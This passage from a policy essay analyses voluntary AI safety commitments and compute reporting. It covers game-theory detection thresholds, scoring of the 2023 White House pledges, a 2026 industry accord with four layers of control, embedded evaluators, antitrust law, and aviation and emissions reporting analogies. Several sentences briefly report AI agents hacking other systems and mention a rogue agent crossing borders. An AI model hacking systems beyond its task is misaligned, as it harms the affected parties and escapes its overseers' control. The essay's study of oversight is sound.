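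The most serious omission is a race with a final prize. If the players know which round is the last, each gains by concealing in that round, therefore also in the one before it, and so on back to the first. If they don't know, the chance of an ending still lowers δ. If there is a 20 percent chance each quarter that someone builds a system so powerful that later reports no longer matter, δ can't exceed 0.8, and a checker must discover concealment within three rounds. Developers who believe that AI will soon automate its own research have reason to think they are in such a race.

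The model also assumes that nobody makes mistakes. Under the European Commission's rules, an honest compute estimate can be wrong by 30 percent, and a rival that treated every such error as a lie would soon end the cooperation. A more forgiving strategy avoids this, but lets a cheat continue for longer before rivals respond.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

The Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

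Companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent. Scores depended heavily on what a company had promised to do.

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Report what its main model can do | 100% |
| Label AI-made sound and images | 92% |
| Share information with other companies | 56% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% |
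| Share non-public information with government | 12.5% |

The labelling score overstates the companies' performance, because half of them made no models that produce sound or images and so passed automatically. The paper also reports two different average scores for protecting model weights, 22.9 percent and 17 percent. The lower figure must be right, because 11 companies scored zero and the other five could have scored at most two-thirds, so the average can't exceed 21 percent.

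The last row matters most for compute reports. Only OpenAI and Anthropic qualified, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, but every company described its model's abilities, which also helps sell the model.

A company with a low score may still have kept its word, because companies had not promised to publish evidence for most of the commitments, and some have good reasons to keep quiet about their security. The scores also can't show whether the promises made a difference, since a company with a high score might have done the same without them. Wang and colleagues found some of the commitments' wording too vague to judge with confidence. They gave Meta credit for protecting children because of its partnerships with two charities, even though encryption on its platforms hides some abuse.

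The White House created no system to monitor the commitments. The first companies signed in July 2023 and this study appeared in August 2025, so a company that ignored its promises could go about two years, or eight rounds of the model, before anyone scored it in detail.

At the 2024 summit in Seoul, companies made a promise that was easier to check, which was to publish safety frameworks for severe risks by the Paris summit of February 2025. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, 20 organisations eventually signed. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, later counted 12 companies with published frameworks, none of them Chinese. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft all published theirs in the days before the Paris summit, which suggests that a public deadline for a visible product changes behaviour. xAI published a draft and promised a final version within three months, but took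 about six.

Companies find it harder to keep to a framework than to publish one. In August 2025, 60 British members of parliament accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published a full account of its safety tests. The delay was easy to see, but the commitments contained no penalty for it.

### Anthropic's decision on pausing

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while others continued. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that critics cited the decision in November when they called Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

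Anthropic announced this change, so rivals and officials didn't have to discover it. Fast detection did not help, because nobody had attached a penalty to the decision. A company that pauses alone is in the same position as the honest developer whose rival conceals, and here its payoff could be far below 0.

A developer that discloses last year's training compute when its competitors don't loses some secrecy but can continue its work, so it gives up much less than one that pauses alone. Anthropic's decision is therefore strong evidence against relying on one company to pause, but weaker evidence against voluntary compute reports.

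### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a one-page pledge at the White House: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, uses the name Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Others call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

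- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, including any attempt to hack other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that does the same;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The text allows the four steps to become law later. It states no consequences for a company that ignores them, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump called the pledge "morally binding".

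Trump's AI task force has since added some structure. Its officials met all six companies in December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that, besides the end-of-month deadline for hiring auditors, the companies set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

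Supporters see the accord as a useful beginning. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers it in many ways a positive step, though one that leaves other questions unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the signatories, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were already "accepting responsibility" for safety.

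Critics object mainly to companies setting the terms. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, argues that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wants legal liability and regulation instead. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from strict rules about who may do them, but the question is fair because a company that chooses, pays and instructs its auditor can pick a lenient one.

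Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to each kind of company and open to public checking. The accord's phrase "robust internal controls" is about as vague as the wording of the 2023 commitments. The same four layers apply to OpenAI and to Nvidia, which mainly sells chips. Audit reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and the accord does not require companies to send them to any public body. The December deadlines improve on the 2023 commitments because outsiders can at least see whether a company has hired an auditor on time.

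The accord provides little basis for compute reporting. Its four points don't include a compute figure or a list of models. Microsoft and Amazon, which own much of the world's AI computing power, did not sign. An auditor could examine compute records while checking a company's controls, but only if the company included those records in the audit contract.

### Outside assessors inside the companies

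In autumn 2026 two developers went further and let outsiders work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes employee-like access for six METR staff and compares them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

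OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The comparison with bank examiners overstates the independence of METR's staff. American bank examiners work for government agencies, and a bank can't remove them. METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation. If they published something damaging, the company could decline to renew the arrangement, and the staff know this when they decide what to write.

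Even so, the assessors could greatly shorten the time before someone discovers concealment, though they may miss it. If an assessor has a probability p of catching a concealed run in each round, honesty lasts in the model only when δ ≥ 1 ÷ (1 + p). The minimum δ is 0.8 if the chance of detection is one in four per quarter, and about 0.57 if it is three in four.

Delays before publication have the opposite effect. If an assessor finds a concealed training run within three months but the company delays the report for another nine, rivals and governments learn of it after a year. For them, k is 4 and the minimum δ is still 0.84. Redacting the compute figure would leave rivals and governments with nothing to compare. An assessor could avoid most of this problem if it had the right to tell a government holder immediately and in confidence, before the public version is released.

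### Antitrust law

American competition law forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade, which can discourage companies from coordinating on safety. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that public support by the companies' leaders for slower AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one.

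Eleven days after the lawsuit, three of those companies and SpaceX signed an accord that requires regular meetings. The president's signature on the accord doesn't necessarily protect them from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge or tacit approval of an agreement among oil companies gave the companies no immunity.

The antitrust risk depends on what the companies share and with whom. An agreement to limit training resembles an agreement to limit output, which is the classic offence. A report on a security flaw has little to do with prices or output. Compute figures are in between, because a rival can use a company's planned computing capacity to estimate how soon that company might release a better product.

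Older US government guidance suggests ways to reduce the antitrust risk. It was written for health care, but lawyers applied it widely. The agencies treated an exchange of prices or costs as safe if an outside party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and at least five companies contributed, with none supplying more than a quarter of any figure. The Justice Department withdrew the guidance in 2023, so meeting these conditions no longer guarantees safety. Still, reporting the combined compute that several developers used last year would be much easier to defend than listing the training runs they plan for next quarter.

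Filing with a government office instead of with rivals avoids most of the antitrust problem, and a legal duty to file reduces it further. Guidance from regulators might be enough to resolve the rest. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed such guidance.

### Pressure from governments, customers and industry

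Companies often regulate themselves to avoid stricter rules. The threat of such rules from Washington is currently weak. On the day of the signing, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change and a lack of consensus had made an earlier House plan obsolete. California, New York and the EU put more pressure on companies because they have laws that are in force or about to take effect.

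Access to a market can support a voluntary scheme, as it does in the EU. In 2025 the EU published a code of practice that developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Most leading American developers signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta still has to obey the Act and prove its compliance in another way, so a developer gains little by leaving the code.

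Access to chips could have a similar effect. If suppliers in the model stop selling new chips to a developer caught concealing, and its later payoff falls from 1 to 0 as a result, the minimum δ for a one-year delay falls from 0.84 to about 0.80. A harsher cut-off would lower it further. Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment, but the four points don't require it to refuse chips to anyone. If several suppliers agreed to refuse, they could face an antitrust case of their own. Governments would have to order the cut-off, as Belfield's plan for a chip agreement assumes.

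Reputation matters more when companies want money from the public. Anthropic sold shares in November, and its prospectus warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". False statements in a prospectus carry penalties, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that deceives customers about its practices. A voluntary promise can therefore gain some legal force once a company repeats it to investors or customers. This works better for a specific promise, such as publishing a yearly compute figure, than for a promise to act responsibly.

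But a company's reputation suffers only for what people find out. On the day of the White House signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had set aside internal safety warnings months before the company's agents hacked other systems. The public learned of this from company emails, not from a safety report. Lawsuits also give companies a reason to stay silent. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack, and any company that files a candid incident report may worry that lawyers will use it against the company.

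An industry body can make honest reporting easier, though it cannot make it compulsory. The Frontier Model Forum runs programmes for sharing information and funding safety research. In the study of the 2023 commitments, its six members averaged 74 percent and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. Membership may not have caused the difference, because the members included most of the largest developers and all six had been among the first to sign the commitments.

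The Forum could collect old compute totals from its members and publish the sum. It would have less success with a member that refused, because the Forum would lose money and information if it expelled a large developer. At the end of 2024, its members were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer was a member.

Companies continue to make promises. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes ten principles that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and others accepted in December after a meeting with King Charles III. A company that signs several overlapping pledges can choose which to emphasise, and outsiders have more commitments to check.

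### Two voluntary reporting systems outside AI

The Aviation Safety Reporting System has lasted for half a century. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a crew from another airline had misread the same instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached other airlines.

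The Federal Aviation Administration opened a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA took over collecting the reports the next year, and its staff remove names before sharing what they learn. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports.

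A US register of greenhouse gases did much worse. Under a 1992 law, the Department of Energy invited companies to report their emissions and any reductions. They could report on the whole company or on selected projects, choose their own baseline year, and report without an outside audit. *Strategic environmental disclosure* (Kim and Lyon, 2011) compared electric utilities' reports with their actual emissions. As a group, the participating utilities reported reductions while their emissions rose. Emissions fell at the utilities that stayed out. The department suspended the programme in 2011, after the Environmental Protection Agency had introduced compulsory reporting for large emitters.

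Both systems were voluntary, but pilots benefited from filing only if they told the truth about a particular event, while utilities gained a good reputation by choosing flattering figures. The aviation system also depended on compulsory rules, since the FAA could punish a reported violation if it learned of the violation in some other way.

AI incident reports resemble the pilots' reports. A body like NASA could hold them, share the lessons without naming anyone, and offer some protection from fines to companies that report quickly. Compute figures are more like emissions figures, because a company that can choose its own method can make them look better. It would have even more freedom to do this when disclosing how it allocates its compute.

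Even NASA's voluntary aviation reporting system wouldn't work as a registry, because a registry has to be complete and voluntary filing can't guarantee that. NASA warns that the system's reports can't show how often an event happens, because nobody knows how many people didn't report one.

### Which reports companies are likely to keep filing

The evidence favours the optimists where filing is easy, outsiders can quickly see who has filed, and filers get something in return. It favours the sceptics where reporting honestly would reveal a filer's plans to rivals and concealment could last for years. The table rates the main kinds of record against these conditions. The ratings are judgements, because no study has directly tested voluntary compute reports.

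| Report or promise | Gain from breaking it alone | How soon others would notice | Likely to last without a law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Basic facts about a released model** | Small | Days | Yes |
| **Compute used for a released model** | Moderate | Months, if someone compares cloud records | Perhaps |
| **Safety incidents** | Moderate | Weeks, or never | Only with protection for those who file |
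| **Planned runs and internal models** | Large | Possibly never | No |
| **Division of compute by purpose** | Large | Months, while assessors have access | Only while the company admits them |
| **A pause in training** | Very large | Weeks, if assessors can watch | No, unless rivals also pause |

A voluntary system could produce a fairly good list of released models but miss the internal ones that matter most for early warning. A law could focus on planned training runs and internal models, and leave a voluntary form to collect the facts that are easier to report. It would also need to cover developers that never join voluntary schemes.

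States face the same problem but have less help detecting violations. No assessor works inside a government's secret data centre, so a violation might go undiscovered for years, which raises the minimum δ above 0.9. The United States and China could more easily keep a promise to warn each other about incidents, because both countries can see a rogue AI agent that crosses a border.

The deadlines of December 2026 and January 2027 are an early but weak test of the Joint Commitment, because each of the six companies could meet them by hiring a friendly auditor and filing the report with its own board. Better evidence of lasting cooperation would be a published contract that lets the auditor see compute records, an auditor free to report problems outside the company, and a signatory that accepts an unfavourable finding without replacing the auditor.
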